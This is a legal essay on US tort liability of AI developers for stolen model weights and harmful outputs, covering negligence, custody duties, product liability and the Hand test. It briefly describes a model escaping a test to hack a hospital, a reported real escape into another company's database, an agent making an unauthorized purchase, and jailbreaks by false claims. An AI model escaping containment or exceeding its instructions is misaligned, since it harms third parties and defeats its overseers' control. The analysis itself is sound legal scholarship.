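# Liability of AI Developers for Security Lapses and for Harmful Model Outputs

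## The two kinds of failure and the legal terms

The liability of AI developers is their legal responsibility to pay for harm connected with the artificial intelligence models they build. In the United States, it falls mostly under tort law, which lets people sue for money over wrongful injuries. Tort law is mainly state law, and judges made most of it case by case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a briefing for members of Congress. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan finds that negligence, liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Courts have yet to settle whether anything stricter also applies.

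An AI developer can fail in two ways. It can mishandle the model by storing it insecurely, giving it to the wrong people, or letting it escape from a test. It can also keep the model secure but release a product that injures its users or the people they deal with. The first large batch of lawsuits concerns chatbots and their users, and in January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle five of them. For mishandled models, lawyers mostly have to reason from older cases about other dangerous things.

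### Model weights and who controls them

A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs, as y = 3x + 1 turns x into y. A large AI model contains a vast quantity of numbers like the 3 and the 1, called model weights, which are set by training rather than chosen by a person. During training, an algorithm gives the model the opening words of a sentence, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the weights as the strengths of the connections in a network loosely inspired by the brain.

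The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Training produces a set of files that can easily be copied, and anyone with a copy can run the model. With modest technical skill, they can also fine-tune it (train it a little further) until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Ramakrishnan cites researchers who did this cheaply with Llama 2-Chat 13B, whose weights Meta had published.

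A developer's control over a model depends on where the weights are. While they are stored only on its own or rented servers, the developer has full control, provided it can keep out hostile governments, criminals and its own dishonest employees. If it transfers a copy to someone it trusts, security also depends on the recipient. For example, OpenAI staff, accompanied by armed guards, carried the weights of the company's o3 model into Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases so that the laboratory could install the model on a supercomputer.

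Most people use AI models through an online service, sending text and getting back text, code or actions, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can therefore log requests, check a user's age or profession, block users or quickly change the model. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found weaknesses in such defenses in every system it tested. Developers also use models inside their own companies, often before anyone outside has seen them, to speed up research or monitor other models. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know little about this internal deployment.

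Open-weight release means publishing the weights for anyone to download and change. The developer can then no longer monitor the model, correct it or take it back. Some arrangements fall between the online service and full publication, giving some people more access than others. Anthropic, for instance, gave one powerful model to a limited group, including those responsible for critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely.

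### Security lapses, harmful outputs and unfit outputs

A security lapse is a failure in how a developer stores, transfers, grants access to or contains a model. For example, a company might leave a model's weights on a server that every employee can read, and an employee might copy the files and sell them. The lapse is complete at that point, even though nobody has been harmed yet.

A harmful output is text, code, advice or action that a model produces and that injures someone. The complaint in *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, filed in a California court in December 2025, alleges that a chatbot confirmed a disturbed man's delusion that his mother was conspiring against him, and that he killed her. The man was an ordinary user of the service, and no theft or hacking was involved.

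An unfit output falls short of what the customer was promised or could expect, whether or not anyone is injured. In early 2025 Operator, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself), spent 31 dollars of a *Washington Post* columnist's money on eggs without any instruction that could justify the purchase. The columnist suffered no harm beyond the lost money.

These categories overlap. If a program sold to pharmacists gives a wrong drug dose, the output is unfit, and it is also harmful if a patient takes it. Working malware is harmful but fit for the purpose of the criminal who requested it. A model that breaks out of a test and damages someone else's computers is harder to classify, because the same event includes a security lapse (the broken containment) and a harmful output (the damage outside).

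### One hospital, three routes

Suppose a developer's model can find and exploit software flaws well enough to break into a hospital's network unaided. An attack with this model overwrites the control software of forty infusion pumps and ruins them. One patient receives a fatal overdose before the nurses notice. The hospital cancels operations for two weeks and loses the income. The hospital has never bought anything from the developer or used the developer's products.

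This could happen in three ways. In a theft, an intruder copies the weights from a poorly guarded server, trains away the safeguards and uses the model to attack the hospital. In a jailbreak, which means getting round a model's safeguards with carefully worded requests, the weights stay on the developer's server. A subscriber to the online service gets past the safeguards by claiming to be running an authorized security test, and the model carries out the attack. An escape involves no criminal. While the developer's staff are testing the model's hacking ability in a sealed environment, the model finds a way out and attacks the hospital's network in pursuit of the goal they set it.

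In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) described two hypothetical computer worms, one that escapes a company's test environment and one that a bad actor builds with a badly safeguarded model. They thought it plausible that the developer would be liable for both under existing law. A real escape occurred in July 2026, when an OpenAI model got out of a contained test and hacked into another company's online database.

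### Negligence

A hospital in this position would bring a negligence claim first. The plaintiff ordinarily has to prove five elements: duty, breach, factual cause, scope of liability and damage. Older accounts combine factual cause and scope of liability into a single element called causation, but the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of the case law, separates them (*For The Defense*, 2010).

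Duty concerns whether the defendant owed the plaintiff any care. Under the *Restatement*, people whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily must take reasonable care, and courts may make exceptions only where they can name a principle or policy that justifies one. For instance, courts have held that a car dealer has no duty to check that a customer holds a valid driver's license. The important point for the hospital is that this duty does not come from a contract. Van der Merwe and colleagues stress that a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so strangers can sue as well as users and customers. How far the duty extends to guarding a dangerous thing against thieves (the custody duty) depends on precedents about anthrax and similar hazards.

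Breach means that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Violating a safety statute is strong evidence of breach, and sometimes conclusive. Ignoring industry standards also counts heavily. *California SB 53* (2025), a transparency law for developers of the most capable models, states in its findings that collective safety depends partly on those developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. This finding expresses the legislature's view, and an injured party such as a hospital could not sue on it.

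Factual cause is usually decided by a "but for" test, under which the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the careless part of the defendant's conduct. Suppose the developer carelessly failed to require a second password on the server that held the weights. If the thief was an administrator who would have known both passwords, the theft would have happened anyway, and the hospital loses on this element. Judges sometimes relax the test when the carelessness is plain. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain decided not to search for a crewman who had fallen overboard and whom nobody had seen for more than five hours. The court made the shipowner pay full damages, though the evidence could not show that a search would have saved him.

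Scope of liability limits the defendant's responsibility to the kinds of harm that made its conduct careless. Leaving a drive full of dangerous model weights on an open shelf is careless because someone might steal the weights and use them, for example to attack a hospital. If the drive instead falls and breaks a visitor's toe, that injury is outside the scope of liability. A developer can also argue at this stage that a later crime was a superseding cause, an act by someone else that relieves the first wrongdoer of liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that the modern trend is to accept this argument only when the crime was unforeseeable, but that judges have latitude in deciding what counts as foreseeable.

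The last element is damage, an injury of a kind that courts will compensate. The patient's death and the ruined pumps both qualify. Emotional distress alone and purely financial loss qualify only in narrow circumstances.

### Strict liability, product liability and warranty

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless. The standard examples are activities that stay dangerous however carefully people conduct them. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of a neighbor who blasts with dynamite and one who keeps a pet tiger. Anyone injured by the danger can sue, including strangers. To decide whether an activity belongs in this group, courts consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much good it does. They are reluctant to add new activities, and there is much dispute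 over whether building powerful AI models should be one of them.

Product liability makes those who sell or distribute a defective product liable for the injuries it causes. According to the Congressional Research Service, a plaintiff must generally prove that the defendant was in the business of selling such products and sold this one in a defective condition, and that the defect caused the plaintiff's injury. The defect may be in the product's design, manufacture or warnings. In principle the plaintiff need not show carelessness, though some tests for a defect come close to requiring it. Third parties can sue as well as buyers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014), so a hospital is not barred merely because it never dealt with the developer. Its claim may still fail, because courts disagree about whether software is a product. There is also no claim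 without a sale or distribution, which in Ramakrishnan's view rules out harm from stolen weights and from models that a developer uses only internally.

A warranty is a promise about quality or fitness, stated or implied by law, that comes with a sale or contract. A seller can state one in an advertisement or a contract. Others arise automatically under the Uniform Commercial Code, the sales statute that nearly every state has adopted in some form. Under these implied warranties, goods must be fit for their ordinary purpose, and for the buyer's special purpose if the seller knows of it and knows that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgment. The drafters had physical goods in mind, so it is debatable how well the Code fits a subscription to an online model. Warranty mainly protects customers, though some states let members of the buyer's household, or a wider group of people, sue when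 they are hurt. The claim requires neither carelessness nor injury, so it suits the 31-dollar eggs, but it does not help a hospital to which the developer promised nothing.

### The economic loss rule

Under the economic loss rule, purely financial loss is usually recoverable only in contract, not in tort. Chief Justice Hecht (2014), writing for the Texas Supreme Court, reasoned that the rule limits liability more definitely than foreseeability can and leaves some economic risks for people to allocate by contract. Courts use the term differently. Some apply the rule to anyone who has lost only money, while many apply it only between parties to a contract, to stop a disappointed customer from suing in tort over a broken promise.

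Whether the hospital can recover its missing income depends largely on what else it lost. Its pumps were also ruined, so its loss is not purely financial. A nearby rehabilitation clinic that goes two weeks without referrals has lost only money, and in most courts it would have great trouble recovering any of it in negligence. The rule against recovering purely financial losses can also leave a person with no tort claim against anybody. Ramakrishnan imagines a negligent developer whose AI sales agent malfunctions and defrauds a consumer. Existing negligence law imposes no duty on the developer in this case. He calls this a remedial black hole and wants courts to fix it by recognizing a new duty.

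### The route or the output

The same model causes the same losses to the hospital in the theft, the jailbreak and the escape, but the developer's mistake differs. In the theft, it guarded a server badly. In the jailbreak, its safeguards could be bypassed with a false story. In the escape, its test environment failed to contain the model. Is the developer liable for how the model reached the hospital, for the output that did the damage, or for both?

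If the developer is liable for how the attacker got the model, the hospital's case is about passwords, access lists and test procedures, and a developer with superb security could recklessly release a dangerous model without being liable on this ground. If the developer is liable for the model's output, the case is about what the model could do and which requests its safeguards let through. The hospital might then have a product liability claim after the jailbreak, because the developer was selling access to the model, but not after the theft, because the developer sold the thief nothing. Liability for both raises the problem of how to treat a single decision that falls under both, such as the decision to train a model with these abilities before having anywhere safe to test it.

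The pumps may also have failed even though the developer took reasonable care at every point. The hospital then cannot recover in negligence. In the theft and jailbreak cases, it can still sue the criminal if he can be found. In the escape case, it can sue only the developer, and would need some form of strict liability to win.

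## The duty to keep model weights out of the wrong hands

If a thief uses stolen model weights to attack a hospital and the hospital sues the developer, the developer can argue that a criminal did the damage and that it never had any dealings with the hospital. That defense fails if the developer owed strangers a duty to keep the weights secure. No American court appears to have decided whether such a duty covers model weights. The closest precedents concern anthrax, guns, rental cars and employee records, and they conflict.

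### The argument for a duty

Lawyers can assemble the case for a duty from the second and third versions of the *Restatement* of torts, which courts often follow but are free to reject. It runs in four steps:

1. The ordinary duty of care covers conduct that creates a risk of physical harm (section 7 of the third *Restatement*'s volume on physical and emotional harm). A company that trains a model able to break into hospital networks, and then stores the files, has created a risk that was not there before.
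2. Conduct can be careless because it gives someone else the chance to do wrong (section 19 of the same volume). Weights on an unguarded server hurt nobody by themselves. Leaving them there is careless because of what a thief might do.
3. A crime does not excuse the person whose carelessness invited it. Under section 449 of the second *Restatement*, if the likelihood of a crime is one of the hazards that made the conduct careless, the crime does not prevent liability. Otherwise a night watchman could sleep through a burglary and blame the burglar.
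4. No principle or policy justifies an exception, such as the burden that a duty would place on many harmless people.

Ramakrishnan accepts this argument for weights. He concedes that courts sometimes make an exception when the harm comes through a crime, but finds that they often decline to when the criminal stole a dangerous thing from the defendant, at least if the harm was highly foreseeable and especially severe. He cites only one decision for this, a Florida case about anthrax, so his claim depends heavily on that court's reasoning.

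### The anthrax case

In the autumn of 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax to addresses in Florida, New York and Washington. One reached American Media, a tabloid publisher in Boca Raton, where Robert Stevens worked as a photo editor. He inhaled the anthrax and died on October 5.

His widow, Maureen Stevens, sued the United States government and Battelle Memorial Institute, a private research company. She alleged that the strain came from the Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, that samples had been missing there as early as 1992, and that the government kept storing and shipping anthrax without adequate security. She accused Battelle of failing to monitor employees who had access to anthrax or to check their backgrounds before hiring them. She could not say who had taken the anthrax or how that person was connected to whoever mailed it.

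The defendants argued that they owed nothing to a stranger and had no control over an unknown criminal. Their lawyers told the Florida Supreme Court that state law gave them no duty to protect the public from lethal materials, according to the *Southeast Missourian*'s *Florida court hears arguments in suit over death of photo editor*. A federal trial judge had allowed the suit to proceed, and on appeal the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, found no Florida precedent that settled the matter. It therefore certified a question to the state's highest court, asking whether Florida law requires a laboratory that manufactures, grows, tests or handles ultrahazardous materials to take reasonable care to prevent someone from intercepting and spreading them.

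In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), four justices held that laboratories handling dangerous materials owe the public a duty to secure them. Justice Anstead started from a Florida rule that anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk must act with reasonable care, and that the duty grows with the risk. The government objected that it had at most failed to act, and tort law seldom holds people liable for failing to help a stranger. Anstead replied by quoting a leading textbook, which explains that courts treat a train driver's failure to blow the whistle as careless driving, even though the driver has, strictly, done nothing. In the same way, poor security was part of how the laboratories carried on a dangerous activity that they had chosen.

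The majority gave great weight to the almost unparalleled danger to the public if anthrax security fails, and to the fact that potential victims can do practically nothing to protect themselves once the material is loose. It also adopted the trial judge's account of an earlier Florida case, in which criminals in Miami attacked a British tourist in a rental car that was identifiable by its license plate. The court in that case allowed a claim against the rental company for exposing its customer to people it should have known were targeting such cars.

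Justice Wells dissented. He thought the law of ultrahazardous activities should govern, which in Florida meant strict liability under the first *Restatement* of 1938. That liability protects only people whom the operator should recognize as likely to be harmed, so he would have answered that a laboratory owes no such duty to the general public. A hospital far from the developer's servers would have trouble showing that the developer should have recognized it as likely to be harmed. Two other justices took no part.

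The majority did little more than let the suit proceed. It was interpreting only Florida law and had to take the widow's allegations as true, and Anstead stressed that she might still fail to prove that careless security had caused the death. That question never went to trial, and in 2011 the federal government paid the family $2.5 million to settle.

### Stolen guns and cars

North Carolina's highest court declined to impose a duty in 2013 on facts that were in some ways worse for the defendants. Bernie Parrish, 52, lived in a building on his parents' property and sometimes had access to their guns. He had faced charges in 2007 that included kidnapping and assault with a deadly weapon. In March 2011 he drove to the workplace of Catryn Bridges, whom he was dating, and shot her in the abdomen with one of his parents' guns. She sued the parents for failing to lock the guns away.

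In *Bridges v. Parrish* (2013), Justice Martin upheld the dismissal of Bridges's claim, which had been dismissed before any evidence was presented. In North Carolina a third party's crime generally counts as unforeseeable, and the exceptions depend on a special relationship, such as that between a landowner and business visitors. Earlier cases had required great care in using firearms, but none had required people to store them in a particular way at home. The legislature had passed many gun laws without making owners liable in this situation. Martin also shared a worry that defense lawyers had raised: if Bridges could sue, so could the victim of almost any violent crime committed with an object stolen from a house.

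Courts disagree even about the duty to keep guns out of the wrong hands. *Estate of Heck v. Stoffer* (2003) involved parents who knew of their fugitive son's criminal history and drug addiction. According to LexPlug's summary, Indiana's Supreme Court held that gun owners must take reasonable care in storing a handgun, even against someone who steals it.

Car cases are usually decided on superseding cause. In Georgia, an owner who leaves the keys in a parked car is generally not liable for the way a thief drives it, unless the owner had good reason to expect trouble, for example because they knew that an incompetent driver had already taken the car on joyrides. Chief Justice Melton (2021), in *Johnson v. Avis Rent A Car System*, applied the same reasoning to a theft from a locked lot. Byron Perry, who washed cars at an Avis site in Atlanta, stole an SUV after closing time and spent a few hours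 looking for a buyer. When the police approached him, he fled at 73 miles an hour in a 25-mile zone and crashed into a wall where two women were sitting. Separate juries awarded the women $7 million and $47 million.

Georgia's Supreme Court agreed that neither woman could keep her award. It assumed that Avis had a duty and had been careless, but held that Perry's crime was the sole legal cause of the injuries. Avis was losing about 500 cars a year from a fleet of some 320,000, but the evidence included only two other thefts that had led to high-speed chases, and the Atlanta site had one earlier theft on record. The court therefore considered a crash after a chase possible but not "probable", which in this area of law means likely enough to deter a prudent person. In a very similar case in 2005, also involving Avis, a Florida appeals court had left the question to a jury because dangerous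 driving may be foreseeable once someone has stolen a car. Justice Ellington, dissenting in Georgia, thought reasonable people could differ and the judges should have respected the two verdicts.

### Severity, foreseeability and control

Severity matters in these cases through the harm a careful owner would have expected before the theft, not through the injuries that followed. Bridges was shot and the two women in Atlanta were badly hurt, yet all three lost, while the widow in Florida could proceed with her suit over a single death. Stolen anthrax can kill a great many people, and few institutions hold it, so a duty to guard it burdens no one else. But millions of households own guns and cars, and Martin was plainly concerned about what a duty would mean for them.

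Foreseeability depends partly on why people steal something. Anthrax has little use to a thief except to hurt or frighten people. Perry took the SUV to sell it, and bystanders were in danger only because the police found him first. A thief could want model weights for either kind of reason. A rival company might copy them to save the cost of training. If someone then bought the files from a disloyal employee of the rival and used them to attack a hospital two years after the theft, the attack would look more like Perry's crash. An attack by a criminal group that stole a model known for its hacking ability would look more like the anthrax mailings. The developer's own safety tests could then count against it, since they might show that it knew what the model could do in the wrong hands. The thief would also have to remove the model's safeguards before the attack, but that step is unsurprising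 and should not break the chain of causation.

The developer's control is the strongest point in the hospital's favor. The Parrishes were dealing with a grown man who lived on their land, whereas a developer chose to create the model and decides where the weights are stored and who can copy them. The hospital can protect itself somewhat by fixing its software and keeping the infusion pumps off the main network, so it is not as helpless as someone opening a letter. But it can do much less against a model that finds flaws nobody else has noticed.

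### Stolen personal data

Courts have much more experience with stolen computer files than with stolen anthrax. Hackers took the names, Social Security numbers, tax forms and bank details of all 62,000 current and former employees of UPMC, a Pittsburgh hospital group, and someone used the data to file fraudulent tax returns. The employees sued UPMC for negligence. The Pennsylvania trial court dismissed the claim because it feared hundreds of thousands of similar lawsuits and found no generally accepted standard of care for protecting data.

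In *Dittman v. UPMC*, Justice Baer (2018) revived the workers' negligence claim. UPMC had argued that merely possessing records is not an act, and that the hackers had created the risk. Baer pointed out that UPMC had required its workers to hand over the data and had then, according to the complaint, put it on an internet-connected system without proper encryption, firewalls or authentication. This conduct created a risk, so the ordinary duty of care applied and the court did not need to consider creating a new one. The hackers' crime did not remove that duty. Under section 448 of the second *Restatement*, a crime is a superseding cause unless the careless person realized or should have realized that they were creating an opportunity that a criminal might take, and UPMC's alleged security weaknesses created such an opportunity. The court also held that Pennsylvania's economic loss rule does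 not bar a claim for purely financial loss if the duty exists independently of any contract.

This reasoning would apply to model weights with very little change. A developer would object to the scope of the duty, as a justice did in a separate opinion in the case (Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, 2018). The justice agreed that UPMC owed its employees a duty but had difficulty with one owed to the public at large, and preferred to base it on the special relationship between the parties. The choice of basis did not affect the employees, but it would decide the hospital's case.

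Georgia's Supreme Court considered the general duty in 2019. An employee of the state's Department of Labor had accidentally emailed about 1,000 people a spreadsheet with the Social Security numbers and other details of 4,757 people who had applied for unemployment benefits or other services, according to Justia's *Georgia Department of Labor v. McConnell*. Thomas McConnell, who was on the list, sued for negligence, relying on a 1982 opinion that described a duty "to all the world" not to subject others to an unreasonable risk of harm. The court disapproved that language and found no other source for a duty, as Midpage's *Dep't of Labor v. McConnell* explains. The court thus rejected the first step in the argument for a custody duty, but nobody had stolen the data in this case, and McConnell did not allege that anyone had misused it.

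Later courts have read the decision narrowly. In *Ramirez v. The Paradies Shops*, Judge Covington (2023), writing for the Eleventh Circuit, applied Georgia law to a ransomware attack on an airport retailer that held the Social Security numbers of more than 76,000 people. The attack exposed those of current and former employees. The court accepted that the company might owe no duty to the public at large, but held that it owed one to people with whom it had a special relationship, including those who had given it their data as a condition of employment. Given its size, the company could have foreseen an attack, so the hackers' crime did not protect it.

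In October 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals followed this reasoning in *Bland v. Urology of Greater Atlanta*. The breach affected more than 79,000 patients and employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Atlanta Urology Practice Data Breach Suit Gets Revived on Appeal* (2025). Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) describes *Bland* as the first Georgia appellate decision to recognize a common-law duty to protect personal data against foreseeable attacks. The court relied on the foreseeability of medical identity theft and on the practice's ability to prevent the breach with reasonable measures.

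Pennsylvania and Georgia therefore now reach much the same result when the victims are a company's own employees or patients, but they differ when the victims are strangers to the company. If a developer in Pennsylvania lost its weights, the hospital could argue that storing them carelessly was conduct that created a risk to everyone. In Georgia, the hospital would first have to show that it had a special relationship with a company it had never heard of, or persuade a court that *Bland* extends beyond patients and staff.

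### Are weights more like anthrax or personal data?

Model weights are stored and stolen in almost the same way as personal data. Both are files on networked computers, and a thief who copies them leaves the originals in place, so the owner may not notice. Nobody can get every copy back. Much the same precautions protect both, and a court that has examined a company's encryption and access controls after a data breach could do the same after a theft of weights.

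Someone who steals a personnel database can hurt the people listed in it, mostly by taking their money. Model weights are not the public's data in that sense, and the people at risk are whoever the thief chooses to attack. They may be killed, as the hospital's patient was. In this respect, stealing a dangerous model is much closer to stealing anthrax than to stealing a database.

A developer has good grounds to reject the comparison with anthrax. Unlike spores, which infect anyone who inhales enough of them, weights do nothing until someone installs them on suitable hardware and gives them a task. Weights also have many lawful uses, and most models could not run a serious cyberattack, so treating every set of weights as an ultrahazardous material would be too broad.

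This objection is persuasive for most models but weak for the most capable ones. A court does not have to classify all weights alike, particularly if it follows Anstead in making the duty grow with the risk. A small translation model might need no more protection than other valuable files, while a model that can break into hospital networks unaided would need a great deal. Anthrax is therefore the better guide to whether a developer owes strangers a duty to secure its most dangerous models, and the data cases better show how a court would examine its precautions.

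### Three ways to lose a model

Ramakrishnan applies negligence to three hypothetical thefts, none of which product liability would cover.

In the insider case, a developer protects its weights poorly against its own staff, and one of them steals the model and uses it to kill many people. *Stevens* is a close match, because the complaint against Battelle was about unmonitored employees with unchecked backgrounds. The Avis case is a harder precedent for holding the developer liable, because Perry was also an insider. A background check would have turned up an earlier episode involving a stolen pickup truck, reckless driving and an attempt to escape the police. One of the injured women sued over his hiring and lost, because Georgia holds careless employers liable only for wrongs that an employee commits during working hours or while appearing to act in the job ("under color of employment").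 Perry was off duty and was only trying to get away.

Melton also gave Perry's record no weight in the claim about the lot's security, because nobody at Avis or the site's operator had known of it. Applied strictly, this rule would favor a developer that never looked into its engineers' pasts over one that looked and ignored what it found. An engineer who copies weights during working hours, using the access that came with the job, is more closely connected to the employer than Perry was, but the attack itself would probably still happen off duty and elsewhere.

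In the interception case, a developer takes too few precautions while physically moving a model to a government body for classified safety testing. A foreign adversary seizes the model on the way and uses it to kill many people. The delivery of o3's weights to Los Alamos was such a transfer, though it had armed guards. The anthrax complaint also covered transfers, alleging that the theft took place either at the Army's laboratory or at another facility to which the Army had sent material.

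Armed guards are evidence that the developer expected someone to try to steal the weights, which makes it hard to call a theft in transit unforeseeable. The developer's better defense is that its lapses did not cause the theft, because a foreign intelligence service would have got past every reasonable precaution. Once the government has taken delivery, the issue is whether the government itself was careless. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows people to sue the United States for its employees' negligence where a private person would be liable under state law, but it may not allow strict liability claims. The government argued in the anthrax case that it does not, and the widow conceded the point.

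In the tester case, the developer decides that its newest model is too dangerous to release and gives a copy to a trusted outside organization so it can study the model's abilities. A malicious insider there steals the copy. Proper checks beforehand would have revealed that the organization was compromised.

The nearest traditional doctrine is negligent entrustment, which covers people who hand a dangerous thing to someone they should know is likely to misuse it, such as a drunk friend who wants to borrow the car. Ordinary negligence fits better here because the organization was honest and the developer's mistake was choosing a bad guardian. The hospital's claim would be strongest if the developer had heard about earlier leaks from the same organization, like the car owner who knew about the joyrides. The organization might also owe a custody duty, because the Florida ruling extends to laboratories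 that only test or handle a dangerous material. The hospital could then sue both, much as Maureen Stevens did.

The hypothetical assumes that adequate checks would have exposed the problem, which would be the hardest fact to prove. A real plaintiff would need evidence of what the checks would have involved, what they would have found and whether the developer would then have kept the copy.

### Proving that the stolen copy did the damage

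When a subscriber attacks the hospital through the developer's online service, the developer's logs may show which account sent the requests and what the model did. If a thief instead runs a stolen copy on other machines, the developer has no record of the attack. The hospital then has to prove that the attackers used a model, that it was this developer's model, and that their copy came from this theft. It also has to prove that they could not have done the same damage without it, which is difficult if a model of similar ability was already free to download. It also has to show that reasonable security would have prevented the theft.

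Ramakrishnan raises the problem for models with published weights, where there are also no logs. He points out that requiring proof of causation perversely rewards a developer for choosing the riskier form of release, because victims will find it harder to trace an attack. Negligence law partly offsets this, since choosing the riskier form without good reason may itself be careless. Developers have a similar incentive to keep poor records of who opened stored weights, because good records would help a hospital harmed by an attack as well as the company's own investigators.

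Judges have often relaxed the rules of proof when those rules would defeat a whole category of deserving plaintiffs. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, some courts presume that the injured person would have heeded a warning. The drug DES harmed the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy, and many victims could not identify the company that had made their mothers' pills. California's Supreme Court allowed them to recover from manufacturers according to their share of the market. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and an accident of that kind happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it.

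Ramakrishnan expects similar leniency toward victims of AI. Juries usually decide carelessness and causation in a single verdict, so a judge can easily be lenient on one when the evidence on the other is strong. His example is a cyberattack on critical infrastructure in which the evidence only suggests that a model made the attack possible.

After a weight theft, this leniency would help most in proving that poor security led to the theft. If a developer left its weights where every employee could copy them, and an employee copied them, Calabresi's rule fits well. It would help less in proving that the stolen model was used to attack the hospital. Market shares would not fill that gap. The DES manufacturers had all sold the same drug to the public, whereas a developer whose model was not used against the hospital did it no harm, however poor its security. The hospital would need technical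 evidence, such as traces of the model's characteristic methods in the attack, or a confession, or intelligence from the police.

*Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) might help where the developer is to blame for the lack of evidence. A father and his young son drowned in the pool of a motel that had provided neither a lifeguard nor the required warning sign, and nobody saw what happened. Because a lifeguard would have been a witness as well as a rescuer, the California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its failings had not caused the deaths. A hospital could argue that logs of access to the weights are a similar safety measure, because they help the developer to stop a theft and also record how it happened. If the court agreed, a developer that kept no logs would have to prove that better security would have made no difference.

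Destroying records is worse than never keeping them, but the penalty may be limited. Avis had destroyed files on its Atlanta site when it knew a lawsuit was possible, and the trial judge told the jury it could presume the files would have hurt the company's case. Melton held that this did not change the result, because the files might have shown more thefts and therefore more carelessness, but not that Avis should have expected a thief to injure bystanders hours later. If a developer deleted its access logs, a court following that reasoning might presume that its security was poor but still require the hospital to show that an attack like this one was foreseeable.

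Some plaintiffs will not get as far as asking for logs. As Covington observed, a data breach victim may know only what the company put in its notice, and companies have good reasons to keep details of their security private. She therefore did not require exact allegations about the retailer's security at the start of the case. According to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Emerging Issues in Data Breach Litigation*, *Bland* allows plaintiffs to make allegations "on information and belief", meaning without direct proof, provided that they allege specific facts. The patients and employees in these cases at least had reason to think that a particular company had lost their data, whereas a hospital attacked with a stolen model might not know that a model had been stolen or which developer to sue.

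## What counts as reasonable security for a model

Suppose a court accepts that the developer owed the hospital a duty, and the evidence shows that the attackers used weights stolen from the developer's servers. The hospital must still prove that the developer breached its duty by failing to take reasonable care. The theft alone does not prove this, because a skilled thief can sometimes defeat good security.

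A jury usually decides whether a developer's security was reasonable. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, jurors must determine how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The law professor Bryan Choi explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) that all AI modelers must meet the same standard, whether they are unpaid hobbyists or paid experts. Not knowing a common technique is no excuse, but modelers don't have to adopt cutting-edge research that practitioners aren't yet using.

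### The Hand test

Federal appeals judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test for when a precaution is required. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was away for 21 hours, and Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone aboard. He compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Omitting the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L.

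No upgrade makes theft of model weights impossible, so the probability to weigh against an upgrade's cost is the amount by which it lowers the chance of theft. In an invented example, a developer could spend $40 million a year on better security, which would cut the yearly chance of theft from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. If a theft would cause $5 billion of harm on average, the upgrade lowers the expected harm from $100 million a year to $25 million. A developer that goes without it is careless, because it would prevent $75 million of expected harm a year for $40 million.

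A second upgrade, also costing $40 million a year, would cut the chance of theft from 0.5 percent to 0.1 percent. It would prevent only $20 million of expected harm, so the developer need not buy it. The hospital's lawyer could hide this by presenting the two upgrades as one package that costs $80 million and prevents $95 million of harm. The developer's lawyer should insist on comparing the cost and benefit of each upgrade separately.

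The $5 billion is the least reliable figure in the calculation. Suppose it represents a 10 percent chance that the thief will carry out an attack costing $50 billion, and a 90 percent chance that little harm will follow. If the chance of such an attack is 5 percent, the first upgrade prevents only $37.5 million of harm and the developer may skip it. At 6 percent, it prevents $45 million and the developer must buy it. No expert could honestly tell a jury whether 5 or 6 percent is right, and even 1 percent or 20 percent would be hard to rule out.

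The other figures are uncertain too, though less so. If the upgrade actually cuts the chance of theft from 1 percent to 0.25 percent, its benefit again falls to $37.5 million. The upgrade's cost is the easiest figure to estimate because suppliers quote prices, although researchers' lost time is harder to value.

Testing what the model can do would narrow the estimated range for the harm, and the developer's liability may depend on that estimate. Ramakrishnan warns, however, that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from running such tests. The results reveal what the company knew, and they can help a plaintiff prove causation and win punitive damages on top of compensation.

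The test counts harm to everyone, including harm the developer could not pay for. A company with $1 billion in assets has too little financial reason to prevent a $5 billion attack, but its limited assets do not make it any less careless. The jury should also judge the risk as a careful developer would have seen it before the theft. This is hard after a disaster, when jurors may doubt that any sensible person would have put the chance as low as 1 percent.

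Few trials involve this kind of arithmetic. The third *Restatement* lists the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of precautions as the main factors to weigh, but it doesn't require anyone to multiply them. In practice, a jury that cannot agree on the numbers will look at what other companies do.

### Custom and *The T.J. Hooper*

In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio forecasts would have warned the crews to take shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver. Although most tug owners did not supply receivers, Judge Learned Hand found the tugs' owner liable in 1932. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) points out that the decision rested on the cost of a radio compared with that of the lost cargo. Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged"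 in adopting new and available devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

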